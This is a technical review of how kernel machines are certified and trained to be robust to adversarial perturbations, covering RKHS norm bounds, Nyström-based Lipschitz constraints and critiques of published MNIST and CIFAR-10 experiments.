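Training uses kernel ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖f‖². The weights γ solve (K + λI)γ = y, where K is the Gram matrix and y lists the target values. The norm ‖f‖ falls as λ rises, so one can increase λ until the norm meets a chosen limit. This takes far less computation than the semidefinite programs used for neural networks.

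Suppose the target is 1 at the point 0 and −1 at the point 1. With λ = 0, the machine fits both targets exactly and has norm 2.25. Raising λ to 0.494 lowers the norm to 1 but shrinks the scores to 0.44 and −0.44. For a single score, the certified radius is the score's absolute value divided by the bound on L. It is 0.44 in both cases because the penalty only rescales f in this symmetric example. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5. With more data, the penalty usually changes the shape of f as well, because it shrinks the rapidly varying parts most.

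Van Waarde and Sepulchre applied their method to the potassium current in a nerve cell. The input is a voltage signal and the output a current signal, each recorded at 21 times. They wanted a monotone model, in which the inner product of the difference between any two inputs and the difference between their outputs is never negative. Replacing each pair (u, y) by (u + y, u − y) turns this requirement into a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With λ = 0.00044 the norm was 0.9903, and the model reproduced the data well, with small errors at the largest voltages. They compared the model only with the data used to fit it and did not test it against adversarial attacks.

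### Neural networks inside an RKHS

The kernel 1/(2 − x·y), for inputs of length at most 1, shows how a neural network can belong to an RKHS. It equals the series

1/2 + (x·y)/4 + (x·y)²/8 + …

Each term of the kernel's power series contributes one power of w·x to the RKHS. For a weight vector w of length 1, the function (w·x)ⁿ has squared norm 2ⁿ⁺¹, so a hidden unit has a finite norm if its activation's power series converges fast enough. For example, sin(w·x) = w·x − (w·x)³/6 + … has squared norm 4 + 16/36 + …, or about 4.45, and norm 2.11. If a network has one layer of these sine units and the absolute values of its output weights sum to at most B, its norm is at most 2.11B. Longer weight vectors raise the norm quickly, which is why such results limit the weights. ReLU has no such series because of its kink, so this argument does not cover it.

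Replacing x·y with the kernel's value and applying the formula again gives kernels for deeper networks. Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, use such a kernel instead of training a network. They search all functions in the RKHS with norm at most B, a set that includes the weight-limited networks. The constraint γᵀKγ ≤ B² is convex, so the search takes polynomial time. The search produces a kernel machine, so the norm bounds that machine's sensitivity rather than a network's.

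Reverdi and colleagues consider infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights of standard deviation s and symmetric random biases, the factor multiplying the kernel norm in the sensitivity bound is s/√2, compared with s from the usual layer-by-layer argument. In simulations with finitely many units, the factor approached its infinite-width value, but convergence has not been proved.

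*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon et al., 2019) applies the idea to deep convolutional networks with trained weights. It uses a nonexpansive multi-layer kernel whose RKHS contains such networks, so the norm ‖f‖ bounds L. Because evaluating the kernel is intractable, the paper approximates the norm from above and below.

The upper bound is a function of the layers' spectral norms and increases with each one. The lower bounds follow from the fact that ‖f‖ is the largest inner product of f with any element of length at most 1. If Φ(x) is the feature vector of x and δ has length at most 1, then Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) also has length at most 1. Its inner product with f is f(x + δ) − f(x), so every attack of that size gives a lower bound on the norm. The length of the gradient at any input gives another. Penalising the largest such value in each batch of training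 images discourages a large norm but cannot guarantee a small one.

The theory also applies only to networks with a smoothed ReLU, which the RKHS contains. Bietti and colleagues trained networks with the ordinary ReLU, and they hope the resulting penalties will work for those too.

### Bietti and colleagues' experiments

In the first experiments, in 2019, Bietti and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on clean test images. The table gives this accuracy in percent, with and without augmentation (adding flipped and cropped copies of the training images).

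| Method | VGG-11 | VGG-11, augmented | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 44.0 | 51.3 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| Spectral norm constraint | 46.7 | 54.1 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial training | 44.4 | 51.3 | 41.9 | 45.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.4 | 54.8 | 45.0 | 49.0 |
| Gradient penalty and constraint | 46.8 | 55.2 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

Weight decay, the usual baseline, penalises the squared size of the weights. The gradient penalty beat it by 2 to 8 percentage points, and adding the spectral norm constraint changed little. The advantage did not always hold with more data. With 5,000 augmented images, ResNet-18 reached 73.1% accuracy with weight decay and 72.2% with the gradient penalty and spectral norm constraint combined. Bietti and colleagues chose each method's settings using 10,000 further labelled images, which someone with only 1,000 images would not have.

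Combining the spectral norm constraint with the adversarial penalty helped more on proteins. Each task was to recognise members of a protein family from 100 training sequences. The score was a version of the area under the ROC curve that counts only the first 50 false positives. Without augmentation, the average score over 51 test tasks was 0.432 with weight decay, 0.583 with the spectral norm constraint, 0.577 with the adversarial penalty and 0.631 with both the constraint and the penalty.

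To test robustness, Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. Constraining the spectral norms did not produce robust models by itself, but it improved robustness when combined with adversarial training. Strengthening adversarial training alone reduced the lower bound on the kernel norm but increased the product of spectral norms. They infer that such a network may be stable only near its training data, which was enough to withstand the attack on many test images.

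They also prove a bound on the error rate under attack, which depends on how many training examples have a small margin relative to ‖f‖. They could not compute ‖f‖, so they divided the margins in their plots by the lower bound on ‖f‖. This makes the normalized margins look larger than they are, so the plots can help compare models but do not certify their robustness.

### Penalising gradients directly

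Hein and Andriushchenko argued in 2017 that the RKHS norm is the wrong penalty for robustness, because it can also penalise higher derivatives of f, such as its curvature. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty uses only first derivatives. For n training points and K classes it is

(1/(nK²)) Σᵢ Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖²,

where f_l is the score of class l. It is small when the gaps between scores are nearly flat around the training points. Adding the same function to every score leaves it unchanged, which is sensible because the predictions don't change either.

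For a kernel machine, each gradient is a linear function of the weights, so the penalty is convex and quadratic in the weights. With cross-entropy loss, the training problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. On MNIST, kernel machines with this penalty had a lower test error than machines with the RKHS norm penalty, and it took larger perturbations to fool them. Their certified radii were smaller than those of the neural networks in the same study. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the smaller radii to their bound on the local slope, which takes the worst case separately for every pair of training points. The penalty gives no guarantee by itself, since f may be steep between the training points.

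*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) approximates adversarial training with a related penalty. For a two-class machine and small attacks that change each input coordinate by at most ε, the penalty at each training point is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The best f then combines the usual bumps with their derivatives, which adds one weight per input coordinate at every training point. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that makes about 47 million weights instead of 60,000. Hein and Andriushchenko kept the usual form, without the derivatives.

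### Adversarial training in feature space

Adversarial training of a kernel machine is hard because f is not linear in the input, so finding the worst perturbation is itself a difficult search. In the RKHS, f is linear. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, therefore let the attacker add any vector d of norm at most r to the feature vector Φ(x) = k(x,·). The prediction becomes f(x) + ⟨f, d⟩, and the attacker can shift it by at most r‖f‖ in either direction. For a target value y, the worst squared error is exactly

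(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)².

The worst-case error from an attack on the features upper-bounds the error from an attack on the input. Changing x to x + δ moves the feature vector by Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x). If this difference has norm at most r, the feature attacker could have chosen it as d, and so can cause at least as much error. With a Gaussian kernel, the bound covers every δ of length up to σr. Ribeiro and colleagues' table of covered perturbations gives a radius about three times larger at r = 0.1, because its formula uses r where the distance between feature vectors requires r².

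However, the feature attacker can also choose perturbations that no change to the input can produce. For example, all Gaussian feature vectors have length 1, but Φ(x) + d usually does not. Yadav and colleagues say that earlier feature-space bounds of this kind are often over-conservative.

The training problem is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by repeated kernel ridge regression, reweighting the examples between rounds. They tested this method on Abalone, a data set for predicting the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

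| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack of 0.1 | Maximum-norm attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Attacks on inputs (maximum norm) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Attacks on features, r = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Attacks on features, r = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Training against a small feature attack barely lowered the score on clean data and improved it considerably under attack. The larger feature attack gave the best result against the strongest attack but lowered the clean score by a third. Training against input attacks barely improved on ridge regression, even under the type of attack it was meant to resist. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that training against feature attacks is easier to optimise. If so, a better search might narrow the gap.

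### Where the norm bound is loose

The norm adds up contributions from the whole input space, while L depends only on where the function is steepest. For example, a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps with σ = 1 and weight 1, spaced so far apart that they barely overlap, has a kernel matrix close to the identity, so its norm is about 10. The steepest slope is still that of a single bump, 0.61, so the bound is 16 times too high. With 10,000 bumps it would be 165 times too high.

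A limit on the norm therefore also limits how much data the function can fit. Keeping the norm of the 100 bumps at or below 5 would halve every score, even though the slope was already low. Cranko and colleagues make this objection in the 2020 version of their paper and argue that the limits on the norm and the Lipschitz constant should be separate settings. Tests by Yadav and colleagues are consistent with this. The norm penalty made little difference to robustness until it was very strong, and then it reduced clean accuracy.

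Cranko and colleagues compared the norm bound with one based on the derivative Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between the partial derivatives of f. The derivative bound was much tighter on 100 random kernel machines. For Gaussian kernels, part of the difference comes from their version of the norm bound, which multiplies the norm by 1 whenever σ exceeds 1, although the smaller factor 1/σ would be enough. They set σ to the median distance between images, which is well above 1 on MNIST. The derivative bound has no closed form, so they approximated it by Nyström sampling.

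## How does Nyström sampling make a Lipschitz constraint tractable?

Cranko and colleagues train a kernel machine f while requiring its gradient ∇f(x) to have length at most a chosen bound L at every input x. On a convex domain, this keeps the Lipschitz constant of f at or below L, but it imposes a separate condition for each of infinitely many inputs. Their method replaces these with one condition on a matrix that has a row for each input coordinate, and estimates that matrix from the partial derivatives of f at a limited number of landmark points. The method constrains the weights γ of a kernel machine, not the weight matrices of a deep network.

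### Why checking random points fails

A simpler plan is to draw random points and require the norm of the gradient at each one to stay within the Lipschitz bound. Each condition is convex because a kernel machine's gradients are linear in its weights γ. This means that if two sets of weights satisfy a condition, so does any average of the two. The difficulty is that this plan needs many points.

Cranko and colleagues give the example f(x) = ½(vᵀx)² on inputs of length at most 1. Its gradient, (vᵀx)v, is longest at the two points ±v/‖v‖. If v has length 1, the steepest slope is 1, and the slope is at least 0.9 only in two small caps around v and −v. These caps cover 3.7% of the disc in two dimensions, less than 1/2,000 of the ball in ten dimensions, and less than 10⁻²⁸² of it in 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image. The slopes at a million random points in 784 dimensions would almost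 certainly all be below 0.25.

The same samples contain enough information to find the steepest slope, provided one combines them. The factor vᵀx is linear in x, so its values at enough independent points determine v. Take v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A single landmark at (1, 0) gives the inner product 3, which is the length of v's projection onto that direction. Adding a landmark at (1, 1) gives a further inner product, 7. Squaring and adding would give 58 instead of 25, because the landmarks overlap. The Gram matrix of the landmarks corrects for the overlap. With the landmarks as the columns of W, WᵀW = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], and the squared length of the projection is

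(Wᵀv)ᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹(Wᵀv) = 2·3² − 2·3·7 + 7² = 25.

Any two landmarks in different directions give the same answer, however far they are from v. In 784 dimensions, 784 random landmarks are enough, because they are linearly independent with probability 1.

### The derivative Gram matrix

To apply this idea to a general kernel machine, Cranko and colleagues treat the partial derivatives of f as vectors in the RKHS. Let gⱼ be the partial derivative with respect to coordinate j, and assume that every gⱼ belongs to the RKHS and that k(x, x) = 1. By the reproducing property, gⱼ(x) = ⟨gⱼ, k(x,·)⟩, so

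‖∇f(x)‖² = Σⱼ ⟨gⱼ, k(x,·)⟩².

The vector k(x,·) has length 1. Replacing it with an arbitrary vector φ of length 1 can only raise the maximum, which gives

max over x of ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ max over φ of Σⱼ ⟨gⱼ, φ⟩² = λmax(GᵀG).

Here G has the functions gⱼ as its columns, and GᵀG is the derivative Gram matrix, whose entry (i, j) is ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. The last step uses the earlier result for operator norms, since the sum is ‖Gᵀφ‖² and G and Gᵀ have the same largest stretching factor. The Lipschitz constant of f is therefore at most the square root of λmax(GᵀG). For MNIST, GᵀG has 784 rows regardless of the number of training images.

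The bound can be loose because the best φ may not correspond to any input. Cranko and colleagues expect it to be tighter than the kernel-norm bound, which takes the worst cases for f and the kernel separately, but this is not always true. For the earlier machine with Gaussian bumps at 0 and 1 and σ = 1, the derivative Gram matrix is a single number, equal to 2 for both the weights (1, −1) and the weights (1, 1).

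| Weights | Steepest slope | Derivative bound | Kernel-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.79 |

### The Nyström approximation

For many kernels there is no simple formula for ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. The Nyström approximation estimates such inner products from values at landmark points. Bucci, Nakatsukasa and Park (2025), in *Numerical Stability of the Nyström Method*, describe it for an ordinary kernel matrix A. Choose r of the n data points as landmarks, let C contain the r columns of A that belong to them, and let W be the r × r block of kernel values among the landmarks. Then

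A ≈ C W⁻¹ Cᵀ,

which requires n·r kernel values instead of n².

The earlier example had points at 0, 1 and 3. With landmarks at 0 and 3, the approximation reproduces every entry in the landmarks' rows and columns exactly. The only remaining entry is the kernel value of the middle point with itself, which is 1 but is estimated as 0.38. If the middle point were at 0.2, close to a landmark, the estimate would be 0.96.

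In *Improved Bounds for the Nyström Method with Application to Kernel Classification*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2011) prove that the method replaces each function k(xᵢ,·) with its projection onto the span of the landmarks' functions, and that the error measures what the projection leaves out. With m random landmarks, the standard bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many landmarks. Jin and colleagues obtain faster rates when the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fall off steeply. They also construct matrices for which no choice of m landmarks can make the error shrink faster than 1/m.

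For the derivative Gram matrix, Cranko and colleagues replace each function gⱼ with a list of n numbers,

g̃ⱼ = K^(−1/2) (gⱼ(w¹), …, gⱼ(wⁿ))ᵀ,

where w¹, …, wⁿ are the landmarks and K is their kernel matrix. By the reproducing property, the inner product of gⱼ with a landmark's function k(wˢ,·) is just the value of the partial derivative at wˢ. These values correspond to the inner products 3 and 7 in the example, and K corresponds to WᵀW. Putting the lists side by side gives an n × d matrix G̃, where d is the number of input coordinates, and the training constraint becomes

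λmax(G̃ᵀG̃) ≤ L².

This constraint is convex because it is equivalent to ‖G̃‖ ≤ L, and the entries of G̃ are linear in γ. Averaging two sets of weights therefore averages their matrices. The norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so if both sets of weights satisfy the constraint, their average does too. With a convex loss such as the hinge loss, the whole training problem is convex.

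The constraint is also at least as strict as checking the gradients at the same landmarks. Each k(wˢ,·) is a unit vector in the landmarks' span, so ‖∇f(wˢ)‖ cannot exceed ‖G̃‖. The constraint also covers every other unit vector in that span, which is how two landmarks could reveal the full length of v.

Inverting the landmark matrix K can magnify numerical errors. Under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, two landmarks 0.001 apart have almost identical rows in K, which gives K an eigenvalue of about 0.0000005. Inverting K magnifies errors in the corresponding direction about two million times. Bucci and colleagues show that rounding errors can ruin the approximation in such cases. They discard the parts of K with eigenvalues below a small threshold before inverting it, and prove that this is stable for landmarks that maximise the determinant of K.

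### Product kernels

In high dimensions, the landmarks' span may miss much of gⱼ unless there are very many landmarks. Cranko and colleagues note that the number required is generally exponential in the dimension. A related result, about prediction error rather than derivatives, has the same problem. *A Bound on the Maximal Marginal Degrees of Freedom* (Dommel, 2024) gives a number of landmarks sufficient for kernel ridge regression to keep its accuracy. For very smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, this number grows with (log(1/λ))²ᵈ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and d is the dimension, so the exponent for MNIST is 1,568.

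Cranko and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by using product kernels, which multiply together one-dimensional kernels:

k(x, y) = k₀(x₁, y₁) · k₀(x₂, y₂) · … · k₀(x_d, y_d).

The Gaussian kernel has this form, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. In the RKHS of a product kernel, the inner product of two functions that are themselves products is the product of the one-dimensional inner products. Write ∂k₀(a, ·) for the derivative of k₀(a, y) with respect to y. The training point xᵃ contributes to g₁ the term

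γₐ · ∂k₀(x₁ᵃ, ·) · k₀(x₂ᵃ, ·) · k₀(x₃ᵃ, ·) · …

and xᵇ contributes to g₂ the term

γ_b · k₀(x₁ᵇ, ·) · ∂k₀(x₂ᵇ, ·) · k₀(x₃ᵇ, ·) · …

In the first coordinate, one has to take the inner product of ∂k₀(x₁ᵃ, ·) with k₀(x₁ᵇ, ·). One of these is a kernel function, so the reproducing property gives the answer: the value of the derivative at x₁ᵇ. The second coordinate works the same way with a and b exchanged. The off-diagonal entry is therefore

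⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = Σₐ Σ_b γₐγ_b · ∂k₀(x₁ᵃ, x₁ᵇ) · ∂k₀(x₂ᵇ, x₂ᵃ) · k₀(x₃ᵃ, x₃ᵇ) · …

and needs no landmarks. (Cranko and colleagues' 2020 version prints the formula for the diagonal in its place.)

On the diagonal, both terms have their derivative in the same coordinate. The first coordinate then contributes

M_ab = ⟨∂k₀(x₁ᵃ, ·), ∂k₀(x₁ᵇ, ·)⟩,

and neither function is a kernel function, so the reproducing property does not apply directly. Cranko and colleagues estimate M_ab by Nyström sampling. For MNIST, only 784 of the 614,656 entries of GᵀG need this, and each involves a one-dimensional problem whose landmarks are single numbers, such as pixel values.

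A few landmarks can be enough in one dimension. For a Gaussian with σ = 1 and both training points at 0, the true M is 1. The derivative function is −y·exp(−y²/2), and the estimates are:

- 0 with a landmark at 0, where the derivative vanishes;
- 0.37 with a landmark at 1;
- 0.85 with landmarks at −1 and 1;
- 0.99 with landmarks at −0.5 and 0.5.

The constraint on this mixed matrix, with exact off-diagonal entries and an estimated diagonal, may not be convex if the landmarks are poor, although Cranko and colleagues describe it as convex too. For example, with two training points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, and one landmark so far away that both diagonal estimates are practically zero, the largest eigenvalue is 0.74·|γ₁γ₂|. The weights (10, 0) and (0, 10) both give 0 and satisfy any limit, but their average, (5, 5), gives 18.4. The fully sampled matrix G̃ᵀG̃ and the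 exact GᵀG do not have this problem.

### When the diagonal has a closed form

Cranko and colleagues sample the diagonal because M_ab generally differs from the mixed second derivative of k₀, which would be easy to compute. But the two are equal for any kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs. Moving y to the right then has the same effect as moving a to the left, so ∂k₀(a, ·) is minus the derivative of k₀(a, ·) with respect to a. The inner product of two such derivatives follows from the reproducing property by differentiating k₀(a, b) once in a and once in b. For the Gaussian kernel,

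M_ab = (1/σ² − (a − b)²/σ⁴) · k₀(a, b),

where a and b are the two training points' values in the coordinate concerned. With a = b = 0 and σ = 1 this gives the true value of 1 used above. The whole derivative Gram matrix of a Gaussian kernel machine is then

GᵀG = (‖f‖²/σ²) I − (1/σ⁴) Σₐ Σ_b γₐγ_b k(xᵃ, xᵇ) (xᵃ − xᵇ)(xᵃ − xᵇ)ᵀ.

Gaussian and periodic kernels do not need sampling, because they depend only on the difference between their two inputs, even though they are the two families for which Cranko and colleagues prove that sampling works.

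The formula also implies a lower limit on the derivative bound. If every training point has the same value in some coordinate, the sum adds nothing to that coordinate's diagonal entry, which is then ‖f‖²/σ². The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so the derivative bound cannot be lower than ‖f‖/σ, the kernel-norm bound. MNIST images have such coordinates because their corner pixels are always blank. Cranko and colleagues found the derivative bound tighter for Gaussian kernels on MNIST, so the difference must have other causes. One is the needlessly large factor in their norm bound. Another is that they took their landmarks from the training images, which are all 0 in the blank pixels, so the estimated diagonal entry there is 0 instead of ‖f‖²/σ². This argument does not apply to the inverse kernel 1/(2 − x·y), for which they also found the derivative bound tighter.

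### How many landmarks the theorem requires

For product kernels in general, Cranko and colleagues prove how many random landmarks are enough. The theorem uses the eigenfunctions of k₀, which are functions e for which averaging k₀(x, y)e(y) over the landmark distribution gives back a multiple of e(x). For a periodic kernel with uniformly distributed landmarks, they are a constant and a series of sine and cosine waves. The theorem makes two assumptions:

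- For every accuracy ε there is a number N such that, for all x, both k₀(x, ·) and its derivative lie within ε of the span of the N leading eigenfunctions.
- These eigenfunctions never exceed some bound Q in size, and their inner products with the derivative never exceed some bound M.

Write the machine as an average, f(x) = (1/l) Σₐ γₐk(xᵃ, x) over l training points, and let c be the largest |γₐ|. If all coordinates share the same n landmarks, where

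n = (5 / 3ε²) · N · Q² · ln(2Nd/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true λmax(GᵀG) exceeds the estimated one by at most

3c (1 + 2√N · M) ε.

The dimension d appears only inside a logarithm because each diagonal entry is a one-dimensional problem and the same landmarks only have to approximate all d entries at once.

The periodic kernel exp(−sin²(x − y)) is Cranko and colleagues' example with period π and σ² = ½. For ε = 0.1, their formulas give N = 17, Q = 1.41 and M = 22.6. With 784 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires about 84,000 landmarks. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, which has 192 times as many dimensions, the number rises only to about 114,000.

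The slack, however, is about 56c, which is a weak guarantee even for c = 1. For this kernel no diagonal entry of GᵀG can exceed 2c², so at c = 1, setting the whole diagonal to zero, without any landmarks, would lower the largest eigenvalue by at most 2. The proof also has a gap at this accuracy, because it uses a bound on a distance as a bound on the squared distance. That step is valid only if the bound is at most 1, and here it is 18.8. The errors are also multiplied by pairs of weights in the sum, so the slack should grow with c² rather than c.

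A smaller ε removes both problems but requires an impractical number of landmarks. For c = 1, reducing the slack to 0.1 takes an ε of about 0.00002, for which the formula gives nearly 7 trillion landmarks on an interval of length π. The theorem shows that the number of landmarks need not grow exponentially with the dimension, but it doesn't help in choosing how many to use. The Gaussian example, where two well-placed landmarks recovered 99% of the true value, suggests that far fewer are needed in practice.

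The Gaussian kernel does not satisfy the second assumption on the whole line, because its known eigenfunctions are not uniformly bounded. Cranko and colleagues replace it with a periodic kernel that equals the Gaussian when two inputs differ by at most half a period. If the data span at most half a period, the trained machine gives the same scores with either kernel. For σ = 1 and a period of 5π, their constants give about 546,000 landmarks and a slack of 166c at ε = 0.1.

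### Kernels outside the theorem

Not every product kernel qualifies. The Laplace kernel that sums absolute differences over the coordinates is a product kernel, but its derivative jumps at the kernel's pointed peak and so does not belong to the RKHS, which violates the first assumption.

For kernels that are not products, whether a polynomial number of landmarks is enough remains open. The main case is the inverse kernel, whose RKHS contains some neural networks. The proof requires bounded eigenfunctions, and Cranko and colleagues point out that eigenfunctions are often unbounded; an earlier paper had claimed the opposite on the strength of an incorrect result. For the inverse kernel they have only a bound on the eigenvalues, for inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball. It guarantees that the eigenvalues have fallen below ε by position

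d^(⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ + 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1 that is 784⁵, or about 300 trillion. The expression grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε together, though more slowly than an exponential. They leave the eigenfunctions to future work, so their use of Nyström sampling with this kernel has no theorem behind it.

### The training loop

In practice, Cranko and colleagues choose most of the landmarks during training:

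1. Start with a small set of random landmarks; their experiments used 15.
2. Train a support vector machine under the Lipschitz constraint that these landmarks give.
3. Search for the inputs where the trained machine is steepest, using L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the gradient and estimates curvature from its recent steps. Run it from ten random starting points.
4. If the steepest slope found is below L, stop. Otherwise add the distinct points from the search to the landmarks and return to step 2.

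Each new landmark is an input where the previous constraint allowed too steep a slope. The next constraint limits the gradient at every landmark, so it prevents that slope. Finding the steepest input exactly is intractable, so the loop may stop without finding a steeper point that still exists.

Cranko and colleagues compared four variants on 400 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with L = 3 and no limit on the kernel norm. Two checked the gradient only at the chosen points, and two used the Nyström constraint. In each pair, one variant added random points and the other greedily added the steepest points found. The Nyström constraint needed fewer points than plain checking, and greedy selection needed about a tenth as many as random selection in their experience. With greedy landmarks, the steepest slope under the Nyström constraint ended slightly below 3, because λmax(GᵀG) overstates that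 slope, which makes the constraint stricter than necessary. The theorem assumes random landmarks, so it does not cover greedy ones.

### Compressing the kernel machine

A kernel machine trained on MNIST in this way has 54,000 terms, one for each training image, which makes training expensive. Cranko and colleagues therefore use a separate Nyström approximation to make the machine itself smaller. They draw 1,000 training images at random as landmarks and represent every image x by the 1,000 numbers

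φ̃(x) = K^(−1/2) (k(w¹, x), …, k(w¹⁰⁰⁰, x))ᵀ.

The score becomes a weighted sum of these numbers, so training adjusts 1,000 weights instead of 54,000. The Euclidean length of the weight vector equals the kernel norm of f. Random landmarks are a reasonable choice for this purpose. Jin and colleagues cite earlier experiments on real data in which uniform sampling performed about as well as more elaborate schemes.

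This compression limits which functions training can produce, but it adds no error to the Lipschitz bound. Multiplying out K^(−1/2) turns the compressed machine into an ordinary kernel machine with 1,000 centres, so the usual method of bounding the slope still applies. For a Gaussian kernel, the closed form for GᵀG then involves only 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of centres. Computing it with matrix products takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, fewer than one ordinary convolutional layer needs for a batch of 256 small images.

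### Several classes and other norms

With ten classes there are ten score functions, and the constraint has to limit how fast the whole vector of scores can move. Let G̃_c be the sampled derivative matrix for class c. Cranko and colleagues require

Σ_c (uᵀG̃_cᵀv)² ≤ L²

for every direction u in the input space and every combination v of the landmarks, both of length 1. The constraint is still convex in the weights, because each term is the square of a linear function of them. Checking it is harder than with one score, since it means maximising over u and v together. They alternate, finding the best u for the current v and then the best v for that u, until neither changes. Each half-step is an ordinary eigenvector problem, but the alternation can settle on a local maximum, in which case the computed value is too small.

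For attacks bounded in the maximum norm, the constraint applies to each class separately and requires uᵀG̃_cᵀv ≤ L for every u with entries between −1 and 1 and every v of length 1. The same alternation works: for a fixed v, the best u has entries of 1 or −1 that match the signs of G̃_cᵀv. For a fixed u, the best v points in the direction of G̃_cu.

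## How robust are Lipschitz-constrained kernel machines in tests?

Cranko and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel machine trained under a Lipschitz constraint withstood gradient attacks better than two Parseval networks. They did not test a Gaussian machine without the constraint, so their results do not show how much of the advantage came from it. In a later, larger study, Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines with no Lipschitz constraint are often fairly robust too.

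### Gauss-Lip, Inverse-Lip and Parseval networks

Cranko and colleagues compared four classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each data set has 10,000 test images. Two of the classifiers, Gauss-Lip and Inverse-Lip, are kernel machines trained under the Nyström constraint, the first with a Gaussian kernel and the second with a five-layer inverse kernel. The other two are Parseval networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, one using ReLU and the other MaxMin.

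The attack was projected gradient descent with a random start and 100 steps. One version used the cross-entropy loss, and the other used Carlini and Wagner's loss, which depends on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 1 to 6 or a maximum norm of 0.1 to 0.6. All four classifiers had a Lipschitz limit of L = 100 for Euclidean attacks and L = 1,000 for maximum-norm attacks.

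Cranko and colleagues plot the accuracies but give no table of values. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, Gauss-Lip had the highest accuracy on all three data sets and in both norms, while Inverse-Lip did about as well as the ReLU network. MaxMin was only slightly better than ReLU under Euclidean attacks but much better under maximum-norm attacks. Switching to cross-entropy strengthened the attack against the Parseval networks but not against the kernel machines, so Gauss-Lip stayed ahead.

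These are empirical robust accuracies, and the limits on L are too loose to give useful certificates. At L = 100, certifying a radius of 1 requires a margin of √2 · 100, or about 141. The standard multiclass hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, which would certify a radius of only 0.007. In the maximum norm, L = 1,000 applies to each class's score separately, so certifying a radius of 0.1 requires a margin of 200.

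A limit of 100 may not have affected the Gaussian machine much. On MNIST its kernel width was σ = 2, and a single bump of that width needs a weight of about 330 before its slope reaches 100. Overlapping bumps can add up to steeper slopes, so the limit may still have mattered. Testing a Gaussian machine with the same width and no Lipschitz limit would have shown whether it did.

Cranko and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They chose the kernel width for accuracy and robustness on validation images, but took the Parseval networks' settings from earlier work.

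Tests with the largest maximum-norm perturbations can't distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier can give that image only one label. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is about 10%. Measured accuracy well above 10% at a budget of 0.5 or 0.6 means that the attack missed perturbations that cause errors.

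The CIFAR-10 experiment measures the robustness of only the final stage of classification. A residual network first converted each photograph into 512 features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cranko and colleagues state in the 2020 version of the paper that all four classifiers took these features as input and that the attacks changed the features, not the pixels. A real attacker would change the photograph, and the residual network could enlarge that change. If the network multiplied distances by 50, a pixel perturbation of length 0.1 would move the features by 5, close to the largest Euclidean attack in the test.

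### Checks for masked gradients

A classifier can also withstand a gradient attack because its gradients are masked, or obfuscated, meaning that they don't provide a useful direction for the attack. This is a concern with the Gaussian kernel because a Gaussian with σ = 1 falls to about four millionths of its peak height at a distance of 5, and its slope is almost as small. Cranko and colleagues rescaled the gradient at each step, which corrects for its size but not for a misleading direction.

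They report several signs that the attack was working. Larger perturbations succeeded more often, and unlimited ones drove accuracy very low. Taking ten steps was much more effective than taking one, and random sampling produced much weaker attacks than using the gradient. They also took ten MNIST images, one of each digit, and tried to turn each into every other digit with a perturbation of length at most 8. The attack succeeded in 89 of 90 cases, and the altered images looked much like the target digits. An untargeted attack changed the predicted label of all ten images.

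These checks show that following the gradients eventually changes the predicted class, but not that the attack finds the smallest perturbation that does so, which determines robust accuracy at smaller perturbation sizes. The 2020 version also attributes Gauss-Lip's robustness to gradients that give little information about how to change the class. Masked gradients behave this way too, so this explanation weakens the case against masking. The 2021 version omits it.

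### The 400-image test

Cranko and colleagues compared landmark choices on 400 MNIST images using a much tighter limit, L = 3. The Nyström constraint with greedy landmarks needed the fewest points to approach this limit, and plain gradient checks at random points needed the most.

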